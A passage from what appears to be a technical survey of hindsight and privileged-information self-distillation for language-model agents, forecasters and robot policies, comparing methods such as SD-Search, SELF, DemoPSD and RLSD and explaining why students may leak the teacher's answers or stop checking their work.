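The same model with the same baseline method scored 75.3% in one paper and 81.2% in the others, and the gap on WebShop is even larger, so differences of this size between papers are weak evidence about which method is best. UniOPSD's 83.6% was also its best score during training. It finished at 79.7%, slightly below GRPO's 80.5% in the same experiment, although it kept its lead on WebShop to the end. StepOPSD, an earlier method that also uses successful attempts, reached 88.4% on ALFWorld.

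AHEAD's gain is surprisingly large given how little the method changes. The teacher alters each token's update by at most 10%, only in failed runs and only in the first third of training, yet the agent gains 13 points. Small early changes can have large effects because they influence which runs the agent produces next. But when Jin and colleagues let the hint writer mark only one error per run, the success rate of the 3-billion-parameter agent on WebShop fell to 47.7%, far below GRPO's 63.3%. Without any hints, the same agent reached 68.0%. It is hard to see why one hint per failed run would be so much worse than none, so part of the variation probably comes from chance in the training runs.

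### Teaching an agent to search

Search agents are the clearest test of whether a hindsight teacher undervalues gathering information. *Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* (2026) examined 698 searches by a 3-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts. The researchers counted a search as useful if removing the relevant passages from its results made the model's final answers worse, which was true of 396 searches. They then gave the teacher a key fact and had it re-score the words of each search. The score fell for 251 of the 396 useful searches (63.4%).

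As in the coin game, training on these scores would discourage the student from looking for information it needs.

Ma and colleagues' method, SD-Search, avoids this by hiding the answer from the teacher. The model attempts each question five times. The teacher sees the queries from each attempt and whether the attempt was correct, but not the retrieved documents, the reasoning or the final answers. GRPO trains everything the student writes, and the teacher adds a second training signal on the words of the queries. Since the teacher can compare queries from successful and failed attempts, it can favour better queries without being able to skip the search.

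With a 3-billion-parameter model, SD-Search averaged 42.8% on seven sets of questions, compared with 40.5% for AutoRefine, a similar agent trained on final results alone. SD-Search took 15.5% longer to train. When the teacher could also see the documents and the reasoning, the average fell by 3.0 points, and the teacher began to favor going straight to the answer. Shuffling the labels that marked attempts as correct or incorrect lowered the average by 2.3 points, and removing them lowered it by 1.4, so the teacher was using the comparison between good and bad attempts.

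*Search-E1* (2026) gives its teacher even less information, only the queries from one successful attempt, in order. It gives priority to the successful attempt with the fewest searches. This could teach an agent to search efficiently, but it could also favour attempts in which the agent guessed correctly after too few searches.

Other methods test a search by its results. IGSD executes both the student's query and the query that the teacher prefers, to check whether the teacher's preference was right. *Information-Gain Calibrated On-Policy Distillation for Deep Search Agents* (2026) rates each search by its information gain, roughly how much the retrieved text helps the model toward the correct answer. The sign of the gain matched the success or failure of the final answer for 82.2% of first searches and 70.0% of later ones.

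Even this measure can discourage searching if a trainer applies it too early. An untrained student writes poor queries, so most of its searches have a negative gain, and training then penalizes searching in general. The average run shrank from 6.06 to 5.29 turns over the first 40 steps. When the researchers phased the measure in, so that the student first learned to search from the teacher, runs stayed at 5.78 turns.

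*Same Trajectory, Different Knowledge* proposes a more direct remedy, ISA-Distill, which scores each search twice, with and without the key fact. It then estimates whether the student could have worked out the fact from what it had already read, and weights the two scores accordingly. Searching for a fact that was already in a document the student had open was probably a waste. But if the fact wasn't there, the teacher's knowledge of it is no reason to discourage the search.

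## Can a student learn to predict what the teacher saw?

A student can also learn from a later event by training to predict it, or to detect signs of it in its current context, without copying anyone's reaction to the event.

Take an edit like the one in the library case, and let y be 1 if the full test suite later fails and 0 if it passes. The student states a probability p of failure, and its penalty is the *Brier score*, (p − y)². If a share q of the edits that look the same to the student end in failure, the average penalty is

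q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part doesn't depend on the forecast, and the second is zero when p = q. With q = 0.3, the average penalty is 0.21 for a forecast of 30%, 0.30 for a forecast of 0%, and 0.57 for a forecast of 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if stating the true probability gives the best average score.

Predicting what the teacher saw leaves some irreducible loss, as copying does, but here the average that the student learns is useful. In the coin game, a student that copies the labels bets at random. A student that forecasts the coin learns that the odds are 50/50 and, if it knows the payoffs, can work out that the safe option is better than either bet.

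A forecast alone isn't enough to choose an action, though. The student also needs a value for each result and a separate forecast for every action it might take. To determine that looking under the cup is worthwhile, it must also work out how it would use what it finds. A forecast about an agent's run also depends on what the agent does next, since the same edit is less likely to end in failure if the agent runs the full tests straight afterwards.

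### Forecasting real events

Public events are a simpler case, because a forecast rarely affects what happens. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. The model could read only information published before a cut-off date. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read later news and recorded whether each event had happened, but it never saw the forecasts. If the model gave an event probability p, the reward was ln p if the event happened and ln(1 − p) if it didn't, so a 90% forecast scored −0.11 when the event happened and −2.30 when it didn't.

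The test questions all came from after the training period. Of these, 293 were from the forecasting site Metaculus, and 500 were generated in the same way as the training questions. To measure calibration, Turtel's team sorted the forecasts into ten bands and compared the stated probabilities in each band with how often the events occurred. The calibration error is the average gap. Lower is better for both measures:

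| Model | Metaculus: Brier | Metaculus: calibration error | Generated: Brier | Generated: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Median of seven such forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |

Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, so the untrained model's forecasts were almost worthless. Training halved its calibration error on Metaculus, but the remaining error of about ten percentage points is large.

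The form of the reward affects how well calibrated the forecaster becomes. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that a reward for being right does not distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so training can improve accuracy while making calibration worse. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), standard GRPO-style training could make a forecaster extremely overconfident.

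In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace one source of distortion to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They prove that, with large groups of attempts, this division changes the target for outcome k from its true probability qₖ to a value proportional to qₖ/σₖ, where σₖ is how much the scores of the model's current forecasts would vary if outcome k occurred.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the model's forecasts cluster tightly around 70%, where they should stay. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 3/7 as large if the event happens as if it doesn't. Dividing rewards by the standard deviation therefore gives the two outcomes weights of 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7, which moves the target to 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target is about 93%. Turtel's team and Ye's team both avoided this drift by subtracting the group's mean reward without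 dividing by the standard deviation.

Ye and colleagues' forecaster also searches for its own evidence. They split its error into an *information gap*, caused by missing relevant articles, and a *reporting gap*, caused by drawing the wrong probability from the articles it found. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 resolved events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecasts at several dates before each result.

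The agent's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on the benchmark Forecast-Dojo and from 0.612 to 0.528 on FutureX. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.771 and 0.680. These scores add up the errors over all options, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. The researchers swapped the evidence that different versions of the agent had collected and found that both searching and reporting had improved. This training can encourage an agent to search, because a search that improves its own forecast also raises its reward.

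A model could also score well by remembering the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that resolved questions may appear in a model's original training data. Ye and colleagues trained only on events that happened after their base model's release, so the model could not have already seen the answers to the training questions.

### Predicting the result of an action

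An agent needs forecasts of what its own actions will cause. SELF, a method from Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, trains a single model both to make these forecasts and to act. After history h and action a, the environment returns some feedback f, such as an error message or the contents of a file. SELF uses f twice. First, the teacher reads it while re-scoring the action, which gives the usual self-distillation loss, L_distil (here the reverse KL divergence, averaged over the action's tokens). Second, the student must predict it:

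L_predict = −average over feedback tokens k of ln P(fₖ | h, a, f before k).

P is the student itself with a different prompt. The total loss is L_distil + 0.2 · L_predict. L_predict is also a KL divergence, from a target that gives all its probability to the token that appeared.

How far the student can reduce L_predict depends on how predictable the feedback is. In one of Guo and colleagues' illustrations, the agent has seen which fields a data file contains and correctly predicts that a script will fail because one is missing. In another, the agent looks up a customer's order and predicts that it was cancelled, but the order had arrived 12 days earlier. More training wouldn't make the second kind of prediction reliable, because the agent doesn't know the order's status until it looks it up.

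Guo and colleagues tested SELF on the retail tasks of τ-bench and on AppWorld, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. SDPO, the self-distillation baseline, had access to the same feedback but didn't have to predict it:

| Training | Retail, 4B | AppWorld, 4B | Retail, 8B | AppWorld, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 16.7% | 35.7% | 22.6% |
| SDPO | 30.4% | 20.2% | 36.8% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 33.3% | 28.6% | 39.1% | 32.1% |
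| SELF | 38.7% | 32.1% | 43.2% | 35.7% |

With the 8-billion-parameter model, SELF beat SDPO by 6.4 points on retail and 10.7 on AppWorld, and it beat GRPO by 4.1 points on retail and 3.6 on AppWorld. SELF uses no rewards. Across the main experiments, it took 16.4 GPU-hours, compared with 41.2 for GRPO and 11.8 for SDPO.

A retail task counts as completed here if any of four attempts succeeds. The 4-billion-parameter model's scores without training and with SDPO match those in the HINT experiments to the decimal, so the two papers may share baseline results, and some of these scores may use a different measure of success. The ablations are more reliable evidence because they vary one part of SELF at a time.

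In the first ablation, Guo and colleagues changed the weight on prediction and measured both student and teacher on the retail tasks. To test the teacher, they let the student try an action, recorded the feedback and restored the earlier state. The teacher then read the feedback and chose its own action.

| Weight on prediction | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.4% | 30.1% |
| 0.1 | 36.5% | 49.1% |
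| 0.2 | 38.7% | 46.7% |
| 0.5 | 35.7% | 44.0% |
| 1.0 | 34.2% | 44.8% |

Without prediction training, the teacher did hardly better than the student, even though it could see the result of a trial action before choosing its own. With prediction training at a weight of 0.2, the student was much better, and the teacher was 8 points ahead of it. Learning to predict feedback seems to help a model interpret feedback when it acts as the teacher. But the best teacher, at a weight of 0.1, didn't produce the best student.

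The second ablation kept the prediction loss and varied the weight on distillation. Without distillation, training lowered the success rate from the untrained model's 27.2% to 20.1% on retail, and from 16.7% to 5.5% on AppWorld. Training a model only to predict what follows from actions doesn't teach it which action to take, and here it also made the model worse at choosing.

Distillation also improved the predictions. A separate model judged whether each prediction matched the real feedback. On retail, 37% of predictions matched without distillation and 73% matched with it. On AppWorld, 9% matched without it and 56% with it. It is odd that the model without distillation did so much worse, since it was trained only to predict. This may be because each round of training uses the current agent's own runs, so an agent that acts badly collects poor training data. Training the predictor on a better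 agent's runs would test this.

Guo and colleagues also tried taking the two losses from different runs. The student then completed 36.6% of the retail tasks, compared with 38.6% when both losses used the same runs. Each figure comes from one training run, so the difference could be chance. Most of the benefit evidently doesn't require using the same feedback for both losses.

### Expecting mistakes before the first step

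SELF predicts one step ahead, whereas *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires a forecast before the run begins. Its agent attempts each task eight times. The model reads each failed run with the correct answer and writes one to three mistakes, each with a general rule that would have prevented it. It then merges the lists from all failed attempts at the same task.

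Separately, the student is given only the task, the available tools and the rules of the environment, and lists the mistakes it expects. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the student that is also given a description of the real mistakes, re-scores this list token by token. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them and its own. This loss is added, with a weight of 0.01, to the loss of an ordinary training method such as GRPO.

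In the library case, a useful entry would be "replacing a function without checking what its callers rely on". The student can't know in advance which test will fail, but it could learn that migrations often go wrong this way. The instructions are to write general rules and not to state the answer, which keeps the target closer to what the student could have anticipated.

These are the scores with GRPO alone and with the extra loss:

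| Benchmarks | 4B, GRPO | 4B, with forecasts | 9B, GRPO | 9B, with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 46.2 | 56.3 | 55.1 | 64.6 |
| Code | 36.9 | 45.2 | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Search | 48.3 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 57.4 |
| ALFWorld | 67.8 | 71.0 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| WebShop | 77.2 | 83.1 | 78.1 | 84.2 |

Adding the method to OPSD produced the largest gain on any benchmark, 24.2 points on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. But that comparison also changed what the OPSD teacher read when it scored the student's solutions. When Zhang and colleagues kept the teacher's context the same, learning to forecast mistakes added 1.7 to 6.7 points on this competition.

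The method can also learn when every attempt fails and GRPO has no differences in reward to compare. With a 2-billion-parameter model on coding tasks, 98% of the groups had identical rewards, and GRPO ended at 0.0% success in training. Adding the forecasts raised this to 60.6% with the same number of attempts. Part of the difference may come from the teacher's access to the correct answers, which GRPO never uses.

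Zhang and colleagues tried forecasting useful knowledge as well as mistakes. In their main ablation, forecasting useful knowledge helped little and sometimes lowered scores, and the student barely moved closer to the teacher on those forecasts. They therefore forecast only mistakes in the main experiments.

The trained agent doesn't have to write its list when it is used. When four trained agents did so before starting on ALFWorld, one gained 5 points and the other three changed by less than 1.5 points. The improvement comes mostly from changes to the model's weights. On coding tasks, for example, the trained agent used more planning language and did fewer calculations in its running text. The list can also be wrong. In one household task, the agent wrongly expected a limit on how many objects the destination could hold, when the limit was on how many the agent could carry. Later training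 can correct such an error, but if it is in the agent's context, it can mislead the agent for the whole run.

### Robots that learn from later camera frames

A student can also learn to notice signs of the future without describing it in words. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to robots that learn from recorded demonstrations. The teacher sees the current camera images and, in the main simulated benchmark, eight later images from each camera. The student sees only the current ones. Each compresses its images into 32 vectors, the only visual information that reaches the part of the model that generates movements.

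The student learns to match the teacher's final vectors. To do this, it has to find details in the current images that indicate what will happen, such as the angle at which a gripper holds a plug. It also learns movements, half the time from the demonstration and half the time from the teacher's prediction.

The compression adds a third term to the earlier split of the teacher–student difference. Let C be everything the student receives, F the later images, G what remains of C after compression, and A the teacher's action. Then

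E[KL(T(· | C, F) ‖ S(· | G))] = I(A; F | C) + I(A; C | G) + E[KL(T̄(· | G) ‖ S(· | G))],

where I is conditional mutual information and T̄ is the teacher's average over everything consistent with G. The first term is information that only the future contains. The second is information that was in the present but that the student lost in compressing it, and the third is the student's remaining approximation error.

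Suppose a lamp beside the cup in the coin game is green after heads and red after tails. The first term is then zero, because the lamp reveals the coin. If the student's summary leaves out the lamp, the second term is ln 2, and including the lamp would reduce it to zero. Without a lamp, the entire ln 2 is in the first term, and no summary can reduce it.

On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the method succeeded in 98.50% of trials, compared with 96.95% for Fast-WAM, the robot model it builds on. He's team also tested versions with parts removed, both there and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the tasks to test robustness:

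| Version | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 97.05% | 53.48% |
| Teacher trained alongside, no copying | 97.35% | 62.83% |
| Student copies summaries only | 97.10% | 59.08% |
| Student copies actions only | 97.50% | 63.10% |
| Student copies both | 98.50% | 63.71% |

The teacher and student share most of their weights, so training the teacher also changes the student. On LIBERO-Plus, this effect accounts for 9.4 of the 10.2 points gained, and copying only the summaries reduced the benefit. Copying mattered more on LIBERO, where the full method succeeded in 23 more of the 2,000 trials than the version without copying. Twenty of those 23 were on the long tasks.

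The researchers then tested six tasks on a physical two-armed robot, with 20 trials per task. Success rose from 29 of 120 trials (24.17%) with Fast-WAM to 45 (37.50%). The difference is a little over twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but the results for single tasks are much less certain. On tube insertion, for example, the rise from 10% to 15% comes from one extra success. The physical comparison also doesn't separate the effect of hindsight from the effects of the other changes to the model.

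*HINT-WAM* (Phuong, Li and Wang, 2026), a second robot method, is unrelated to HINT and closer to ordinary copying. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the student with a small add-on that reads the next part of the demonstration video. The teacher's advice can vary with a future that the student can't see, and a student that averages this advice can fail badly. If the teacher sometimes steers left around an obstacle and sometimes right, the average goes straight into it.

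HINT-WAM therefore trains the student to reproduce the spread of the teacher's actions. Its loss, the energy score, pulls the student's sampled actions toward the teacher's while pushing them apart from one another. On 90 simulated tasks, this raised the success rate from 78.88% to 85.18%, while training with a loss that averages the teacher's advice raised it only to 79.02%. When the teacher saw video from a different demonstration, the student reached 80.28%, so most of the gain depended on the teacher seeing video from the matching demonstration.

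Phuong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem in which a hidden variable determines which of two actions is correct. A student that averages the two actions never lands near either, while one trained with the energy score lands near one of them 92% of the time. But this measure counts either action as a success, and the student still can't tell which is correct. Reproducing the spread of actions is therefore enough only when either action would be safe.

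Copying can also go wrong when the teacher is built on a weaker model. In a pilot experiment, Phuong and colleagues built a teacher on the originally released model instead of the version they had fine-tuned for the new tasks. This teacher had hindsight, but its underlying model was much weaker and completed only 15.56% of the 90 tasks without hindsight. Training the student on this teacher's advice, with the averaging loss, lowered the student's success rate from 55.0% to 47.5%. The pilot covered 20 tasks with 10 trials each, so the drop is 15 trials out of 200 and could be partly chance. Still, a student can learn such a teacher's weaknesses along with its hindsight, which is a reason to start both from the same weights.

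## Why do some students act as if they still had the answer?

A model trained by self-distillation can cite a solution it was never shown. Yang and colleagues give an example from a model whose teacher had read a worked solution. When asked whether a sample mean lay within a dollar of the population mean, the trained model wrote that "the reference solution uses 9 values" and assumed there were nine prices. Later it wrote that the reference solution's answer was "No", which contradicted its own calculation, so it started again.

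This kind of leakage became steadily more common over 100 training steps, while accuracy on held-out questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. One way to measure leakage is to search for telltale phrases. The list in *Steering the Teacher* (2026) includes "official solution", "sample solution" and "the user provided". This method misses cases where a model relies on a remembered answer without mentioning it.

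### A different push for every hidden answer

Yang and colleagues explain this by splitting the difference that drives each training step, which is the teacher's probability minus the student's. With T̄ again standing for the averaged teacher, it has two parts:

T_u(v) − S(v) = [T̄(v) − S(v)] + [T_u(v) − T̄(v)].

The first bracket moves the student toward the averaged teacher. The second depends on the hidden answer u and averages to zero. Suppose the student in the coin game gives bet A a probability of 20%. The averaged teacher gives it 50%, so the first bracket is +0.3, while the second is +0.5 after heads and −0.5 after tails. Once the student reaches 50%, the first bracket is zero, but the second is still +0.5 or −0.5.

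Early training therefore mostly teaches what the teachers have in common, which would explain the quick gain in accuracy. Later, each example mainly pushes the student toward its own hidden answer. These pushes cancel on average, but they needn't cancel over a whole training run, because each step starts from the weights the previous one left. Yang and colleagues argue that the pushes build up in the weights as links between particular questions and their answers. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the teacher acquires the same links and can make more use of the hidden answer, which strengthens the next pushes.

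### Is the student memorising answers?

Links of this kind lower the training loss only if they help with questions the student sees again. Suppose the cups in the coin game have serial numbers, and training uses the same hundred cups over and over. The student can memorise how each coin landed and bring its loss down from ln 2 to zero, but this doesn't help it predict how a new cup's coin landed. If every cup in training is new, memorising doesn't lower the loss. Hossain and colleagues also note that each training problem has one fixed reference solution, so a capable enough student could in principle infer something about the solution from the problem. Such a student could reduce even the part of the loss called "irreducible".

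If memorisation causes leakage, then leakage should grow with repeated passes over a small set of questions and shrink with more varied data. Larger batches should also reduce it, because the pushes from independent questions partly cancel. With 256 such questions in a step, their average is typically a sixteenth the size of a single push.

Yang and colleagues' set-up seems to have given the student little chance to memorise. In their main experiments, each step used 256 questions from a set of about 123,000. If the leakage experiment did the same, its 100 steps covered about 25,600 questions, and the student may not have seen any of them twice.

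A simpler explanation is that the teachers share the phrase. Each has a reference solution in its context and may tend to mention it, whatever the solution contains. Averaging the teachers then preserves the phrase, so the supposedly harmless part of the update teaches it to the student. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) offers some evidence. The researchers gave a teacher a private outline of the reasoning, found points where it strongly disagreed with the student, and let it continue the text from there. Some continuations pointed out an error, but others referred explicitly to the outline, so a student that learns to write like this teacher will also refer to an outline it doesn't have.

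Yang and colleagues also tried narrower training targets. Leakage was worst when the student learned only the teacher's most likely token, and lowest, though still rising, when training covered only the student's own most likely token. Both explanations fit this result, but they call for different fixes. More varied data would reduce memorisation but wouldn't remove a phrase that all the teachers share. A trainer could address the shared phrase by rewording the teacher's prompt or leaving those tokens out of the loss. A direct test would compare repeated with fresh questions, and real with unrelated reference solutions, and count how often the phrase appears in each case.

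### A teacher with no reason to hesitate

A stray mention of a reference solution is easy to spot. It is harder to notice that a student has stopped checking its work.

Bayes' rule shows why a teacher that has the solution discourages checking. If the model's predictions with and without the hidden solution r are consistent with each other, then

T(v) / S(v) = P(r | context, v) / P(r | context).

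The ratio is the factor by which writing v makes the hidden solution more likely. A correct step raises that likelihood, while the word "wait" usually lowers it, because finished solutions rarely include pauses to reconsider. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 2%, the ratio is 0.1, and training makes the student write the word less often. Yet for a student without the solution, stopping to check may be the best move, just as looking under the cup was in the coin game.

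Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured this with a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 100 mathematics problems that it found hard. They varied what the model could read and counted ten words that express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check". The last column is calculated from their averages:

| In the model's context | Correct | Tokens | Doubt words | Per 1,000 tokens |
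|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Full solution, with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| Final write-up of the solution only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer the model wrote after reading the full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |

With the full solution, the model wrote much less, and it also expressed doubt only a third as often per token.

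Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on 800 of its own correct answers, written either without help or with the full solution in view. Training on the unaided answers lowered its score on the 2024 AIME competition only slightly, from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on the answers written with the solution in view lowered that score to 20.2%, and lowered the score on MATH500, an easier set of problems, from 92.2% to 65.5%. These answers were about one-sixth as long as the unaided ones, though, so they may also have left out working that the model needed.

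*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of hesitation. It fine-tuned four models on 800 of their own reasoning traces, generated with expressions of uncertainty suppressed. All four then solved fewer of the 30 AIME problems, by two, four, two and six. A difference of two problems means little individually, but the strongest model's drop from 15 to 9 is more convincing.

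On-policy self-distillation had a similar effect in Kim and colleagues' experiments. With the full solution in the teacher's context, the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. When the teacher was shown only the final write-up, the score still fell, but by less.

In chemistry, the same method shortened the model's answers and raised its training score faster than GRPO did. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how many kinds of task the training covers. A student can do well on a narrow set of tasks with short, confident reasoning, but on unfamiliar problems it needs to notice when an approach is failing. If they are right, more varied training data would help against memorisation, but the student's loss of hesitation would do more harm.

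### Models that reason at length lose the most

*Thinking models* are trained to write long reasoning, with checks and changes of direction, before they answer. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, trained five of them against copies that could read full solutions. These are average scores on three mathematics competitions:

| Model | Before | After |
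|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% |

The smallest model lost 17% of its original score. In a separate experiment, two instruction-tuned models, which answer more directly, each gained 0.6 points after training on Countdown, a number puzzle. But these gains are tiny, and in the same experiment one thinking model lost 1.1 points while another gained 1.6, so the type of model doesn't fully determine the result.

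Performance seems to suffer because the teacher sees a solution that the student doesn't. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from a larger model that saw only the problem, its average score rose to 39.2%. When the larger model also saw the solution, the average fell to 35.0%. Training cut off answers at 4,096 tokens in both cases, so that limit can't be the whole cause of the drop.

The drop in performance appeared mainly when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. Above 32,000 tokens, they did the same or worse, and their answers were noticeably shorter. The teacher's answers were also short, but it could still succeed because it had the solution, whereas the students learned its brevity more reliably than its success.

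Kaur and colleagues also looked for *forks*, positions where the teacher gives no token a probability above 25%, so several continuations remain open. Adding the full solution to the teacher's context reduced the typical share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5% in a thinking model's rollouts, but the share stayed near 6% in an instruction-tuned model's rollouts. At points where a student reconsidered its work, adding the solution made the teacher penalise changes of direction that it had otherwise favoured. After training, the students wrote fewer words of checking, backtracking and doubt, even relative to answer length.

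These losses seem to conflict with Hossain and colleagues' results. Their Qwen3-1.7B started from almost the same average on the same competitions and gained 3 points from standard self-distillation. The difference probably comes from the kind of rollout used in training. When Kaur and colleagues switched off thinking during training but left it on for the test, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0%, almost exactly its score before training. Hossain and colleagues apparently also trained on rollouts without thinking, since they traced much of the teacher–student gap to the teacher's thinking-mode template. They also selected among saved checkpoints, which can hide a late decline.

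*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) also found that when the solution changes the teacher's predictions more, it doesn't necessarily help the student more. Giving the teacher the solution increased its divergence from the student nearly twice as much on rollouts with thinking as on those without, yet the largest lasting gains came from rollouts without thinking.

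### Less hesitation, more uncertainty

Hossain and colleagues proved that copying an averaged teacher can make a student less decisive. Such a student can still hesitate less, because a model can spread its probability over many options while almost never stopping to think.

Suppose a problem has four plausible methods, and the student can start on one of them or write "wait". Each teacher has read a solution that uses one particular method, and all four methods are equally common. *Entropy*, −Σ p · ln p, measures how spread out the probabilities are:

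| | "Wait" | The four methods | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 80% | 5% each | 0.78 |
| One informed teacher | 1% | 96% for its own, 1% for each other | 0.22 |
| Averaged teacher | 1% | about 25% each | 1.43 |

A student that copies the average has almost twice its original entropy, but it has nearly stopped hesitating. It picks a method at random and sticks with it.

The measurements fit this explanation. In Hossain and colleagues' training runs with the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the student's entropy reached 0.70 under standard self-distillation and 0.49 when they trained only on successful attempts. Robert and Qader describe an experiment by Nicolicioiu and colleagues in which self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's average success rate from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. Its solutions became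 less varied, even though its entropy was higher than that of the same model trained with GRPO. Entropy also reflects differences in wording, so it can be high when a model writes out the same method in many ways.

One reason a student may narrow to fewer methods is how trainers choose what the teacher reads. If the teacher reads a random successful attempt by the student, that attempt will usually use the most common method. Rarer correct methods then get little support and can disappear. An average score doesn't show this loss, so a trainer should also track success over several attempts.

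### How much depends on the answer itself

The teacher's advantage could come from the hidden solution or merely from a prompt that promises one. When Hossain and colleagues had a model continue failed attempts, they also varied what the teacher's prompt contained and repeated the test with a larger model. These are the shares of continuations that reached the right answer:

| In the teacher's prompt | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
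|---|---|---|
| True reference solution | 77% | 67% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% |
| Reference solution with every trace of the answer removed | 51% | 50% |
| Empty space for a solution | 37% | 41% |
| Solution to a different problem | 32% | 37% |
| Student's own prompt, no reference | 37% | 50% |

The prompt with an empty reference made no difference to the smaller model and lowered the larger model's success rate by 9 points. Given the reasoning without the answer, the larger model did no better than the student alone. Most of the teacher's advantage with the larger model therefore depended on knowing the answer, so a student can't carry that advantage over to a new problem.

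A teacher can still help for reasons unrelated to the hidden content. Hossain and colleagues cite work in which a student improved even though its teacher had read a solution to a different problem.

### Showing the teacher less

If the teacher's access to the answer causes the problem, a trainer can give the teacher less revealing information instead. Robert and Qader rank error feedback, hints and plans as safer than full solutions, based on whether the student could reconstruct the information for itself. They note that the evidence supports only parts of this ranking.

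In a comparison by Kara and Ersoy, one teacher read a critique that kept the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote only the wrong ones. Its student scored 5.3 points higher than one whose teacher had read the reference solution. Reading the full solution changed the teacher's probabilities at every token, including those in correct steps, whereas reading the critique changed them mainly in the wrong steps.

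Yu and colleagues compared several forms of help for the teacher on C-Eval, a set of exam questions. Students scored 59.5 when the teacher saw the final answer, 63.0 when it saw nothing extra, and 71.3 when it saw step-by-step hints. The teacher was a stronger model than the student, so the result may not carry over to self-distillation. Kaur and colleagues tested the final answer in self-distillation and found smaller gains on short answers and smaller losses on long ones than with a full solution.

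Another method, AR-OPD, mixes two teachers, one that reads only the first half of the solution and one that reads all of it. The student's target for each token is the first teacher's probability plus 60% of the difference between the two teachers' probabilities. If they give a token 10% and 90%, the target is 58%. The method reduced the number of shortcuts in the student's reasoning by more than a fifth.

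### Following the teacher less where it disagrees

A trainer can also keep the full solution and limit how closely the student follows. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, treat strong disagreement between teacher and student as a sign that the hidden solution is driving the teacher's advice. (They are a different team from the ones behind SERL and Hindsight Supervised Learning.) At each token, the student's target is proportional to

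T(v)^(1−α) · S(v)^α,

where α rises with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, up to a limit of 0.15.

Even at the limit, the protection is slight. If the student gives "wait" a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 1%, the target is 1.6%. The average α was only 0.03 to 0.06. But small differences add up over training, and the students ended with 33–98% more entropy than students trained with SDPO.

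The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, physics and materials science. DemoPSD averaged 65.1% on new questions of the same kind, SDPO 63.4% and GRPO 60.5%. The gap between DemoPSD and SDPO was much larger on GPQA, a benchmark with harder questions, where DemoPSD scored 54.4% and SDPO 46.5%. SDPO's score on GPQA chemistry fell from 40.5% to 28.6% during training, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The quick progress in chemistry that Kim and colleagues saw can therefore hide a loss on unfamiliar questions.

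The gains on familiar questions are less certain. Li and colleagues tuned a sensitivity setting for each subject, and in biology the advantage disappeared at another value they tried. Their proof that the method reduces leakage is also weaker than it sounds, because it defines leakage as the squared difference between the teacher's and student's log-probabilities, then multiplies this by (1 − α)², so the result has to be smaller. The method also doesn't distinguish shortcuts from corrections. When the teacher identifies a real mistake, it will disagree with the student at that point, and the student will follow it less there.

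### Letting the reward set the direction

In RLSD, Yang and colleagues' remedy, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the teacher only adjusts by how much. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) shows that moving toward a better teacher can make a student worse, so the teacher shouldn't always determine the direction of the change.

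Take three possible answers, with these rewards and probabilities:

| | Excellent (reward 1) | Mediocre (0.5) | Bad (0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 60% | 1% | 39% | 0.605 |
| Student | 1% | 89% | 10% | 0.455 |
| Student after a small step | 2.2% | 81.4% | 16.4% | 0.429 |

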